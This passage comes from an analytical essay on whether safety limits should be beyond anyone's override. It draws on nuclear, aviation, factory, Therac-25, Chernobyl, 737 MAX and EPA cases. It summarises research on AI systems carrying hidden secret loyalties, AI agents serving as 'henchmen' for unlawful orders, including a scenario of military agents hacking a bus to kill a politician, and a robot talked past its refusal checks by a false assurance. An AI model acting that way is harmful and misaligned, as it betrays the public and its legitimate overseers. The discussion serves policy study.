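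Where the owner relies on automatic protection, a demand from the grid has no effect once the reactor gets too close to its limit, however badly the grid needs the power and however senior the person asking. NERC's standard would not penalise the owner for refusing on safety grounds, so the company also has a legal right to refuse the demand that the device blocks. The provision is narrow, however. It applies to demands for output, it lets an owner rely on a human operator instead of a device, and the same section of Part 53 keeps the emergency departure for public safety.

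### A pilot's authority and the aircraft's limits

A pilot has wider legal discretion than a nuclear operator. eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations, makes the pilot the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires, without anyone else's approval. The pilot has to send a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) also requires a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance to tell the controllers as soon as possible.

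The procedure is probably lighter because a pilot may have very little time. eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives the same authority to someone flying a small drone from the ground, so the lighter procedure does not depend on the pilot's own life being in danger.

Section 91.3 covers rules, but many airliners also have limits built into their flight-control software. These envelope protections keep the aircraft within a safe range of speeds, bank angles and loads. They also limit the angle at which the wing meets the air, because a wing at too steep an angle stalls and stops producing enough lift. Airbus and Boeing have differed on what happens when a pilot pushes against these limits.

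On an Airbus A320 in normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from exceeding set limits with the sidestick. With the flaps up, pulling the stick fully back produces at most about 2.5 g, or two and a half times the normal force of gravity, and the aircraft will not bank beyond about 67 degrees. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower angle once the bank passes roughly 35 degrees, but a pilot who keeps pushing against it can bank further.

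If an Airbus pilot and a Boeing pilot each see a mountain ahead and want to pull up at 3 g, section 91.3 gives them the same authority, but only the Boeing pilot can use the main controls to exceed the limit. The argument for the Boeing design is that an airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times its limit load, which is 3.75 g if the limit is 2.5 g, and bending the aircraft is better than hitting the mountain. The argument for the Airbus design is that a frightened pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once without stalling or overloading the wings, and so may reach the steepest safe climb sooner than a pilot who has to feel for the limit.

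Regulators have certified both designs, so they evidently do not think a pilot's "final authority" requires manufacturers to let the pilot override every limit.

Airbus pilots can still remove some of the protections by switching off particular computers or air-data units in the cockpit. The aircraft then reverts to a mode with fewer protections, as it does when certain sensors or computers fail. The 777 likewise has a switch that disconnects its primary flight computers. An Airbus crew can therefore bypass the protections but not override them with the sidestick, and the bypass takes time and technical knowledge that a pilot heading toward a mountain may lack.

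### Factory machines and process plants

If a machine needs to run with a protective device disabled, EU law requires the manufacturer to fit a mode selector that locks in each position or another control, such as a password, that limits the function to certain operators. The 2006 Machinery Directive sets four conditions for running a machine this way. Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, keeps the same four.

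The employer then decides who may run the machine without its protection by choosing who gets the key. Turning the key does not allow full production. On a machine with a moving slide, for example, a technician might be able to lower the slide slowly while holding down a button, and the slide would stop when she let go. The key gives its holder both permission and the physical ability to run the machine without its protection, but only within limits the manufacturer has already set.

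The rules on emergency stops are stricter, since no operating mode may disable one. But they protect a person's decision to stop the machine, not a sensor's reading, so they are only a partial model for Liu's clause. The manufacturer must also make it possible to keep a log of interventions and new versions of the safety software for five years after each upload. The log would show a change to the software, but not necessarily who turned a key or when.

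In process plants, the main guide is the standard IEC 61511. Regulators such as HSE treat it as good practice, though it is not law. It allows a plant to keep running with part of a safety system bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures will reduce the risk enough in the meantime. The plant must also set a maximum time for the bypass and control access to it. For example, if a tank's level sensor needs repair, the plant might bypass it for two hours while an extra operator watches a separate gauge, ready to shut the process down by hand.

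These conditions apply to planned bypasses. Once a safety system has tripped, IEC 61511 ordinarily requires it to hold the process in a safe state until someone resets it. The standard has no comparable procedure for continuing to run the process while the danger remains.

The two provisions can undermine each other. If a tank trips because its level really is too high, the system cannot be reset while the sensor reads high. But a supervisor who bypasses the sensor and then presses reset may be able to restart the process with the tank still too full. Bypass and reset are each legitimate at other times, but used together here they amount to an override, which only access controls and staff discipline prevent. A non-override clause for process plants would have to cover bypasses after a trip or it would achieve very little.

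### The rules compared

| Field | Who may decide | Condition | Physical means | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid instruction (NERC) | The company receiving it may refuse | Obeying is physically impossible or would violate a safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirement | None specified | Notice to whoever gave the instruction, and a copy of the requirement |
| Reactor restart after exceeding a safety limit (eCFR) | The Commission | The owner has reviewed the cause and the corrective action | None specified | The owner's report and review |
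| Reactor, public-safety emergency (eCFR) | A licensed senior operator or a more senior company official | Immediate need, and no adequate action within the licence is apparent | None specified | Report to the NRC within an hour |
| Reactor, national security emergency (eCFR) | The owner, for objectives set by the national command authority | Immediate need, and no suitable action within the licence is apparent | None specified | None specified in the provision |
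| Reactor, demand from the grid (eCFR) | An automatic system or a qualified operator must be able to refuse | The demand could threaten safety, or the equipment can't meet it | Protection system, control system or operator | None specified in the provision |
| Flight rules (eCFR) | The pilot in command | An emergency requires immediate action | None specified | Written report if the FAA asks |
| Airbus flight envelope | Nobody through the sidestick in normal operation | The crew must first disable the protections | Switching off computers or air-data units | Flight recorder |
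| Boeing 777 flight envelope | The pilot | None in the controls | Extra force on the controls, or a disconnect switch | Flight recorder |
| Machinery, EU | Whoever has the key or password | Four conditions, including reduced risk and sustained action on the control | Lockable mode selector | Log of software interventions |
| Process plant, IEC 61511 | Whoever the plant's procedure names | Other measures reduce the risk, and the bypass has a time limit | Bypass with controlled access | The plant's bypass records |

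### Permission without a switch

Nuclear and aviation law often permits a person to break a rule in an emergency without giving that person a device that defeats the interlock. Sections 50.54(x) and 91.3 are the clearest cases. But a regulation that doesn't mention an override switch is poor evidence that none exists, since crews may have valves, circuit breakers and computers within reach. The Airbus is better evidence that legal authority can exist without the means to override, because the pilot can't override its protections with the sidestick even when the law fully authorizes the pilot to depart from the flight rules.

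Factories and process plants are an exception to this pattern. Their rules provide for a device that lets people run equipment without protection, but restrict its use with keys, slow speeds and time limits. Warships go further with the battle short, a switch that keeps equipment running when its protective trips would otherwise shut it down.

The difference probably depends on what engineers can foresee. They know that a technician will have to reach into a machine or replace a sensor, so they can design a safer way to do it. Three Mile Island's designers could not have built a switch for a situation they had not imagined. For such emergencies, regulators have relied on people's judgment and asked for an explanation afterwards.

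The closest existing practice to a non-override clause is a machine that rejects a particular command. An Airbus rejects sidestick commands that would take it outside its flight envelope, a reactor can automatically reject a demand from the grid, and a process plant rejects a reset while the sensor still detects danger. These limits are all narrow, and in the aircraft and the process plant, someone with technical access can still get past them by another route.

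The history of section 50.54(x) is the most direct evidence against a ban with no exceptions. The NRC had such a ban, found that it could stop people from protecting the public, and replaced it. Liu could fairly reply that the NRC's old ban was far broader than hers. It covered everything in the licence, down to the timing of routine tests, whereas WRS is supposed to cover only limits that guard against severe or irreversible harm. The case is also weak evidence about whether a reactor's automatic shutdown should have an override, because isolating the accumulators broke a written rule and the NRC did not describe it as overriding an interlock.

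That reply has some force, but it doesn't refute the NRC's main reason, which was that an accident may unfold in a way nobody has analysed. Interlock thresholds are based on much the same analyses as written procedures, so if the procedures can be wrong in an emergency, the interlock can be too. An operator can depart from a procedure far more easily than bypass an interlock.

Liu's emergency protocol, unlike her clause, is much like the nuclear rule. Both let an identified person accept responsibility for going ahead in an emergency. Liu's protocol has a stricter time limit and stricter record-keeping, since nobody may alter the record. But the NRC's rule is stricter about the decision itself, because the owner must see no adequate alternative that the licence allows and may face enforcement action if the choice was unreasonable. Under Liu's protocol, a governor with a valid credential could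 restart the hot battery without first checking whether another generator was available for the hospital.

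## Why put a safety limit beyond the reach of the people in charge?

The NRC let plant staff depart from their licences because it trusted trained people on the spot more than a rule written years earlier. People who favour a non-override clause trust them less. They worry that an operator may be in a hurry or have stopped noticing alarms, that an order may be fake, or that the official giving it may be abusing his power. Each worry is a reason to put a limit out of reach, but they don't all support the same kind of limit.

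### The Therac-25 and its proceed key

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients. Leveson and Turner pieced the events together from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, because a cone-shaped filter in front of the patient absorbed so much of the output. A turntable moved the filter into place. If the strong beam came on without the filter in place, the patient received a huge dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits to prevent such errors. In the Therac-25, AECL left out some of this hardware and relied on software for much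 of the protection.

When the software detected a fault, it stopped the treatment in one of two ways. After a "suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "pause", the operator could press the P key, for "proceed", to continue with the same settings, up to five times. If the fault was still there, the operator had overridden the stop with a single keypress.

At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine paused after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to continue, and it paused again. After four such attempts the machine suspended itself, and a technician found nothing wrong with it. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads; a typical single treatment is about 200. She died of her cancer that November. According to the autopsy, she would have needed a hip replacement because of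 the radiation damage if she had lived.

The operator was following normal practice. Pauses were common, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to them, and that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Someone who met ten harmless pauses a day would press P about 2,500 times in a working year without hurting anyone, and would come to press it largely out of habit.

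After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator told AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend the treatment, so that operators could no longer just press a key to proceed. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. The regulator also asked for an independent interlock on the turntable, which AECL did not install at the time.

Removing the P key would have prevented only part of the harm. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and changed it to "e" for electron so quickly that a software bug left the machine wrongly set up. The patient felt something like an electric shock. The console reported "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescription. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She pressed P, and the beam hit him again as he was getting up. He died five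 months later. Without the key he would have escaped the second exposure, but the first may have been enough to kill him, since simulations suggest that the machine could deliver 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second.

Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction for another patient. This time the intercom worked, and after the first exposure she ran into the room without pressing P, but he died too. A ban on overrides would not have saved him, because he received the overdose before the machine tripped.

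An interlock that kept the beam from coming on could have saved both men. The Therac-20 provides unusually good evidence for this because it contained the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 kept blowing fuses and tripping breakers whenever a new class of students used it. He traced the failures to the odd ways beginners edited the settings. The bug killed patients in Texas but was only a nuisance in Chicago, because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off.

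The comparison supports independent hardware more directly than it supports a ban on overrides, though the two are related because a blown fuse is difficult to override on impulse. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) states the general principle that it should be easy to put a machine into a safe state and hard to put it into an unsafe one. She also complains that investigators often blame operators for accidents caused mainly by bad design. The Tyler operator acted on a display that reported an underdose, so it is unfair to count her as someone who saw the danger and went ahead anyway.

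### What the disabled protections did at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep some of the cooling pumps running. They had disabled several protections beforehand, and the reactor exploded. That summer, Soviet experts told an international meeting that the operators' violations were to blame. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency largely accepted this at first, but revised its view in the agency's report *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7.

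Staff at Chernobyl could easily disable some safety systems or block automatic shutdowns by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals, and their procedures allowed this in some circumstances. The chief engineer authorised them to block the emergency cooling system, and they ran the reactor at half power for about 11 hours without it. Liu wants to make this kind of administrative approval ineffective.

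But the IAEA group concluded that the missing cooling system had no effect on the accident. The staff had also blocked a trip that would have shut the reactor down when the turbines stopped. Normal procedures required them to block it at low power, and the group thought the trip might only have destroyed the reactor a little earlier. A third protection, against low water levels in the steam drums, was still partly working, and the group doubted it would have mattered.

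A shutdown might not have helped because of the reactor's design. More steam in the core could speed up the nuclear reaction, which produced more heat and therefore more steam. The rods meant to stop the reaction could also briefly increase it. When fully withdrawn rods started to drop back in, their graphite sections pushed water out of the lower core, and the reaction there sped up. The group considered this "probably a decisive contributory factor", though it did not claim to be certain what started the final surge. Engineers had discovered the effect at a Lithuanian plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it.

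INSAG-7 still criticises the operators for withdrawing too many rods, which broke a written rule about the reactor's minimum reserve of control. The equipment that calculated this reserve was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. Nobody had connected it to the automatic protection, so the reactor did not shut down automatically when the reserve ran low, and a non-override clause would have had no automatic shutdown to protect.

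Chernobyl is therefore weaker evidence for such a clause than the list of disabled protections makes it seem. It does show how casually people can treat a bypass once it becomes routine. According to the IAEA group, the Soviet authorities responded to that problem by prohibiting bypasses of the emergency protection while a reactor was at power and introducing a two-key system for the bypass. They also sped up the shutdown system and reduced the effect of steam on the reaction, which no rule about overrides could have done.

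### Deciding in advance

Someone who expects to choose badly later can remove the choice now. Philosophers and economists call this precommitment. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster took his main example from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears and tie him to the mast, and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him. He is still the captain when he gives that order, but the crew keep him tied.

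The economist Thomas Schelling gave a different reason for limiting one's own choices in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Losing an option can strengthen a person's position, because pressuring someone who can't give way is pointless. For example, a robber gains nothing by threatening a bank manager if a time lock keeps the vault shut until morning. Similarly, a head office that wants production to resume has little reason to bully a plant manager who can't lift the limit.

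Chernobyl is a better example of this problem than of the harm done by disabled protections. The test plan called for 700 megawatts of power. When the staff could not get the reactor back to that level, they changed the plan on the spot and went ahead at 200. The IAEA group called such unapproved changes the most reprehensible of the operators' actions. It recommended that staff stop a test when the plan fails and assess any change through a process worked out beforehand. An interlock on the test equipment could have forced the staff to stop, although shutting down this reactor was itself dangerous.

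The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, also limits what counts as evidence. Leveson writes that people may base safety decisions only on observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. An engineer cannot argue that a doubtful part will probably hold, because nobody can verify a probability about the future. Liu excludes appeals to probability in much the same way. Leveson reports that the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and lost none in the programme over the next 54 years. The whole programme produced that record, so it doesn't show how much the evidence rule contributed. Also, unlike the governor with an hour of reserve power, an engineer who needs better evidence can run another test.

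One difficulty in applying Ulysses' solution to machines is that he had himself tied up, whereas the designers of a battery restrict its operators and the hospital that depends on it. Elster came to stress this difference in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), arguing that people who write constitutions often bind others rather than themselves. Designers who wouldn't be harmed by a stoppage may set a limit too cautiously, or not think about the stoppage at all.

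The other difficulty is that the later judgment may be the better one. Schelling discussed a woman who, before labour, asks her doctor to withhold anaesthetic even if she later begs for it. Her earlier decision is calmer, but she makes it without feeling the pain. Precommitment works well if the emergency mainly changes the pressure on the person deciding, but badly if it mainly changes what that person knows. In the hot battery case, both change. A useful test is whether the battery's designers would have set the same limit had they known about the hospital and its failed generator.

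A calm decision can also be a bad one. In 1983 AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety without including software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification. After the Hamilton accident, AECL altered the turntable's switches and claimed that this had reduced the hazard by a factor of at least 100,000, even though it could not establish what had caused the accident. Leveson and Turner found that the machine had also injured a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, where staff had relied on AECL's claim when they dismissed that possibility.

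Nobody was rushing the people who made these errors. The case for fixing a limit in advance therefore depends on someone independent checking the limit first. A manufacturer that wants to lock a limit permanently should have to meet a higher standard than AECL did, because operators won't be able to correct its mistakes.

### Forged orders and false assurances

Suppose someone phones the operator of the hot battery, imitates the governor's voice and orders a restart. Or suppose the real governor calls and says, wrongly, that a fire crew is standing by. If the battery's controls respond only to the temperature of the cells, neither call can lead to a restart, even if the operator believes the caller.

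Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University encountered the problem of false assurances in 2015, when they wanted a 23-inch-tall humanoid robot to turn down unsafe commands. They described the experiment in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (2017). The robot used sonar to detect obstacles and drops. When someone told it to walk forward near the edge of a table, it replied that there was no support ahead. The person repeated the command, and it replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the command again. The robot walked off the table, and the person caught it.

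Ackerman's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* lists five checks the software ran before acting. It checked whether the robot knew how to do the task, was physically capable of it, and could do it now. It also checked whether the speaker had the authority to give the order and whether the action broke a rule, such as a rule against dangerous movements. In another demonstration, the robot refused a command because the speaker did not have the right relationship to it.

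None of these checks could show whether the promise to catch the robot was true. Briggs and Scheutz acknowledged that a malicious person could have tricked the robot into walking off the table and damaging itself. Checking the speaker's authority doesn't solve this, because someone authorized to give orders may still be lying or mistaken. Liu's emergency protocol has the same weakness, because it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the governor's stated reason is true.

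A stricter rule, never to step where its sonar found no support, would have protected the robot from the trick, whatever anyone promised. But it would also have kept the robot from obeying the person at the table, who really did intend to catch it. In another demonstration Ackerman describes, a person who knew that a wall wasn't solid told the robot to walk into it. A robot that accepted no assurances would have stopped there unnecessarily. A better design might use a sensor to check that someone's hands were in place. That would make the limit more accurate without letting anyone talk the robot past it.

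An attacker could still get around a limit that ignores orders, for example by cooling the thermometer on the battery or rewriting the controller's software. Both would count under Wu and colleagues' test of who can make an action happen. But these attacks require access to the machine, or at least to its controls, while a false order may require only a phone. If the limit also ignores the governor's genuine credential, stealing that credential won't help an attacker get past the limit.

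People sometimes suggest that a machine should protest and then obey. Briggs and Scheutz tested something close to this by asking people to make a robot knock down towers of cans. When the robot obeyed at once, everyone had it destroy the red tower. When it pleaded that it had worked hard on that tower, and eventually knelt and made sobbing noises, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing. The experiment involved no danger, so it is better evidence about sympathy than about safety, but it suggests that a protest can make people reconsider even when they could insist. A protest would do little to stop someone who had planned the deception, since he would just repeat the order.

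### Officials who misuse their power

Governments, even dictatorships, have always needed soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders and keep them in power, and those people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, warns that if AI could do their work, a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company might be able to seize power with very few accomplices, even in an established democracy.

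Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen. Institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Someone could build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI systems. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves, including those for designing weapons and planning strategy. The fear in the first case is that machines will obey too well, which makes a machine that ignores orders sound attractive.

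Lawyers have proposed a different remedy. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should serve the people who direct them but refuse to break the law for them. It defines an AI agent as a system that can do computer-based tasks as well as a human expert. It calls the alternative an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its boss. The paper is mainly concerned with government, whose officials have great power and are often immune from lawsuits.

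The proposal extends the old principle that an employee or other agent has a duty to obey only lawful instructions. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the commander in chief. Human officials also have a selfish reason to refuse, because they could go to prison. An AI agent has no such fear, so O'Keefe and colleagues want its designers to build in the refusal. They compare the agent to a knife that could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade. We don't blame ordinary knives for stabbings, but it would be reasonable to require this one to retract.

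The comparison makes the proposal sound like a safety interlock. But a knife that retracted whenever it touched skin would be no use to a surgeon, and the one in the example has to recognise murder. A temperature or distance limit can't make that kind of distinction. The battery's thermometer gives the same reading whether the governor wants to save patients or burn down a warehouse. Refusing illegal orders is a different rule from refusing all orders that would exceed a limit, and the two rules disagree in many cases:

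| Order to the battery's controller | Law-following AI agent | Non-override clause |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful, within the limit: supply the town from a cool battery | Obeys | Allows |
| Lawful, beyond the limit: supply the hospital with a cell at 63 °C | Obeys | Blocks |
| Unlawful, within the limit: cut off a district that voted against the governor | Refuses | Allows |
| Unlawful, beyond the limit: overheat the battery to start a fire | Refuses | Blocks |

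The order to cut off a district's power is the most serious problem for anyone who hopes physical limits will restrain tyrants. An official can do a great deal of harm by shutting things off, but switching off a battery is always within its limits, and most safety limits are there to make stopping easy.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who wants to punish a prisoner, so she forges a doctor's note to make the pharmacist withhold the daily medicine he needs to save his eyesight. If an AI agent replaced the warden and forged the note, the prisoner might have nobody he could sue. A law-following agent should refuse to forge it. No safety limit on a machine would trip, because the harm comes from withholding medicine.

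Another of their examples better supports physical limits. In a scenario set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her election opponent. They hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A law-following team would refuse the order. An interlock that physically kept the bus from steering through a barrier could also save him, provided the agents couldn't override it through the bus's software. It would work without anyone having to decide whether the order was legal, and it would also protect the passengers from an ordinary steering fault. But the president could still try to have him killed another way.

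The two approaches also need very different technology. An interlock needs a sensor and a threshold, while a law-following agent has to find the relevant law, interpret it and apply it to the facts. O'Keefe and colleagues reject the older idea of programming in a few fixed rules. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, and they expect later systems to be good enough. They accept that current training methods give no strong guarantee that even a system that understood the law perfectly would obey it. They would also let an agent take some legal risks and would not make it follow every minor law. That flexibility may be sensible for an office worker, but Liu wants limits that don't allow it.

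The remedies that Davidson and colleagues recommend are even less like a limit tied to a temperature reading. They want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. These measures address who controls the machines. A limit on how close a police robot may come to a person might slow down a coup, but it would also obstruct a rescue, and commanders would raise similar objections to limits on weapons. Officials planning a coup could also order robots built without the limit.

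One advantage of a fixed limit over a law-following machine is that new laws don't change it. A government that controls the legislature can make its abuses legal. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on constitutional law and independent courts to prevent this, but an authoritarian government may attack those first. If it succeeded, a law-following agent might have to carry out the new laws, while the battery would still disconnect at 60 °C until someone replaced its controls.

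## What happens when the limit itself is wrong?

A limit that nobody can lift stays in force even when its sensor is broken, or when its designers never considered the people who would need the machine to keep going. Sensors failed on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, and 346 people died in the crashes. In the United States, the designers of limits on fire engines and ambulances had not considered crews who needed their vehicles to keep running in an emergency, and the regulator changed its rules.

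### A faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tend to push the nose further up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. If a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

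On 29 October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was in no danger of stalling. The captain raised the nose with a switch on his control column, but MCAS pushed it down again about five seconds after he released the switch. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

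The pilots had ways to override MCAS. A switch on the column reversed each movement of the tail, and two switches on the centre console cut power to the motor that moved it. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same Lion Air aircraft, used the console switches and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and its safety analysis assumed a crew would respond to an unwanted movement of the tail within about four seconds.

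The Ethiopian crew had the authority to override MCAS and a switch to do it with, but these weren't enough. They cut power to the motor that moves the tail, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the hand-operated wheel. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

These crashes bear only partly on Liu's clause, because MCAS made the aircraft move, whereas her rules keep machines from acting. Her rules might have blocked MCAS, since under them ambiguous data is a reason not to act, and the two sensors on the Lion Air flight disagreed throughout. But a broader ban on overriding safety software would have removed the console switches that saved the earlier flight. The crashes are a strong argument against giving software final authority over an aircraft's controls, but a much weaker one against an interlock that holds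 a press still.

US regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle gets too steep, and weakly enough that the pilots can counter it by pulling back on the column. The comparison makes false trips less likely, and the other two changes reduce the danger if one still happens.

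### Emergency vehicles that lost power

Limits on diesel engines are closer to the kind Liu has in mind, since they hold a machine back. They come from two devices that clean the exhaust. The first is a filter that traps soot and needs heat to burn it off regularly. A long-distance truck produces plenty of heat, but a fire engine spends much of its time idling or driving slowly, so its filter can clog. The engine's computer may then reduce power or speed.

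The second device sprays diesel exhaust fluid, a urea solution, into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. An engine runs well without the fluid, so to make drivers refill the tank, manufacturers programmed engines to lose power if the driver kept ignoring the warning lights.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the pollution standards that led manufacturers to fit both devices. EPA's *Heavy-Duty Highway Program* (2012) acknowledged that a "nontrivial number" of emergency vehicles would cut power or speed even while responding to an emergency. Fire chiefs also described engine computers taking over to clean the filter while crews were pumping water, which could change the pressure in the hoses. EPA thought relatively few vehicles had trouble with their filters and called the risk to the public indirect, but it still considered the problem serious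 enough to act on because losing power on the way to a fire could be "a matter of life or death".

The limit on the fluid, which slows the engine when the tank is empty, protects air quality but doesn't make anyone at the scene of a fire safer. The limit on the filter also protects the engine and the people nearby. Soot in a clogged filter can burn out of control at more than 1,000 °C, and the filter may crack or melt. Even so, some manufacturers had already disabled that protection on emergency vehicles. EPA understood their reasoning to be that a wrecked engine would be less serious than one that lost power during a rescue.

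Federal rules already allowed people to disable emission controls in a temporary emergency if they restored them as soon as possible afterwards. But this did little to help a firefighter whose engine computer had just cut the power, so the 2012 rule let manufacturers change how the vehicles worked. They could ask EPA to approve special settings for fire engines and ambulances, such as cleaning the filter more often, or fit a device that relieves the pressure when the filter clogs. They could also remove the power cuts for emergencies. Nobody raised a serious objection, and the rule took effect on 7 August 2012, according to EPA.

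The exemption was narrow. Emergency vehicles made up less than one per cent of heavy diesel vehicles on the road, the engines had to carry a label, and owners generally could not make the changes themselves. A driver who kept ignoring the warnings after the emergency might be guilty of tampering.

Under this rule, the manufacturer changes the limit beforehand with the regulator's approval, so nobody in the fire engine has to override it. EPA's *Emergency Vehicle Rule SCR Maintenance and Regulatory Flexibility for Nonroad Equipment* (2014) came closer to creating an override. It let manufacturers of off-road engines give operators a way to get short-term relief from emission controls in an emergency, for example when they needed the machine to protect human life.

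### The same limit on ordinary trucks

EPA has since loosened the exhaust-fluid limit for diesels in general, after truckers and farmers complained that broken sensors had slowed their vehicles to a crawl. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that a failed sensor sometimes cuts an engine's power even when the tank has enough fluid and there is no emissions problem.

EPA (2025) responded first with guidance for reducing power in stages. Trucks, Parts, Service's *EPA announces end to 5-mph DEF derates for new and existing trucks* gives the figures for heavy trucks. Previously, a fault could limit a truck to 5 miles per hour after four hours. Under the new schedule, the engine loses 15 per cent of its torque, or turning force, after 650 miles or 10 hours, and 30 per cent after 4,200 miles or 80 hours. The truck slows to 25 miles per hour only after 8,400 miles or 160 hours.

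In March 2026, EPA told manufacturers that they could measure nitrogen oxides in the exhaust instead of using sensors to check the quality of diesel exhaust fluid. In July, it proposed ending the power cuts on new diesel engines and relying on warning lights and sounds instead. EPA's timeline of these steps does not mention emergency vehicles (EPA, 2026). Clark (2026), in *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*, reported in mid-November that EPA was still reviewing the changes.

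Environmental groups object that drivers can ignore a warning for as long as they like. *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), by the Natural Resources Defense Council and seven other groups, estimates that if 2 per cent of heavy road vehicles ran without the fluid, the extra pollution would cause between 16,200 and 37,300 premature deaths by 2055. At 20 per cent, the range is 156,000 to 347,000. The groups chose both percentages as illustrations, so the death estimates are not forecasts.

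EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026) says it would keep almost 90 per cent of the cut in nitrogen oxides expected from the existing standards. But that figure apparently leaves out drivers who let their fluid tanks run dry. Energy Marketers of America (2026), a federation of fuel sellers' associations, points out that EPA has not projected how removing the power cuts would affect emissions. Many of its members sell the fluid, so they have a financial interest in the limit, but the federation doesn't defend all of it. It proposes that a faulty sensor or loose wire should trigger only a warning. The engine would lose power, modestly and after a delay, only if the system had reliably confirmed an empty tank, the wrong fluid or deliberate tampering.

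NRDC's figures also suggest why a delay might be sensible. The groups estimate that a $3.50 gallon of fluid cleans the exhaust from about 50 gallons of diesel, with health benefits worth up to 54 times its price, or $189. A truck that gets 6.5 miles per gallon burns 50 gallons of diesel in 325 miles, so driving 500 miles without the fluid would do up to about $290 of harm. That may well be less than the cost of stranding the truck and its load. But the harm grows with distance and could reach almost $4,900 over 8,400 miles, whereas the driver needs to stop for a refill or repair only once.

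### Weighing a ban against overrides

A simple calculation can help compare a ban on overrides with a rule that allows them. Suppose that when a limit trips and stops a machine, the danger is real with probability q. Running the machine causes a loss H if the danger is real and no loss if it isn't. Keeping it stopped causes a loss L in either case. Officials who are allowed to override the limit do so with probability a if the danger is real and probability b if it isn't.

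Under a ban, the machine stays stopped after every trip, so the cost is always L. If officials may override, the expected cost is:

q × [a·H + (1 − a)·L] + (1 − q) × (1 − b)·L

The first part covers real dangers. Officials wrongly restart the machine with probability a and otherwise leave it stopped. The second part covers false trips, where only the failure to restart costs anything. Multiplying this out gives:

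L + q·a·(H − L) − (1 − q)·b·L

The ban is better when this exceeds L, which means:

q·a·(H − L) > (1 − q)·b·L

The left side is the expected extra cost of restarting into real danger, and the right side is the expected saving from ending false trips. Suppose H is 100 and officials judge fairly well, overriding 10 per cent of real trips and 80 per cent of false ones. The table compares the two sides for different values of q and L. All the numbers are invented.

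| | Stopping is cheap (L = 10) | Stopping is expensive (L = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of trips are real (q = 0.9) | 8.1 against 0.8: ban overrides | 3.6 against 4.8: allow them |
| 50% of trips are real (q = 0.5) | 4.5 against 4.0: ban overrides | 2 against 24: allow them |

With these numbers, the loss from stopping matters more than the reliability of the sensor. If the loss is small, a ban on overrides is still slightly better when half the trips are false, but if the loss is large, the ban is worse even when nine trips in ten are real.

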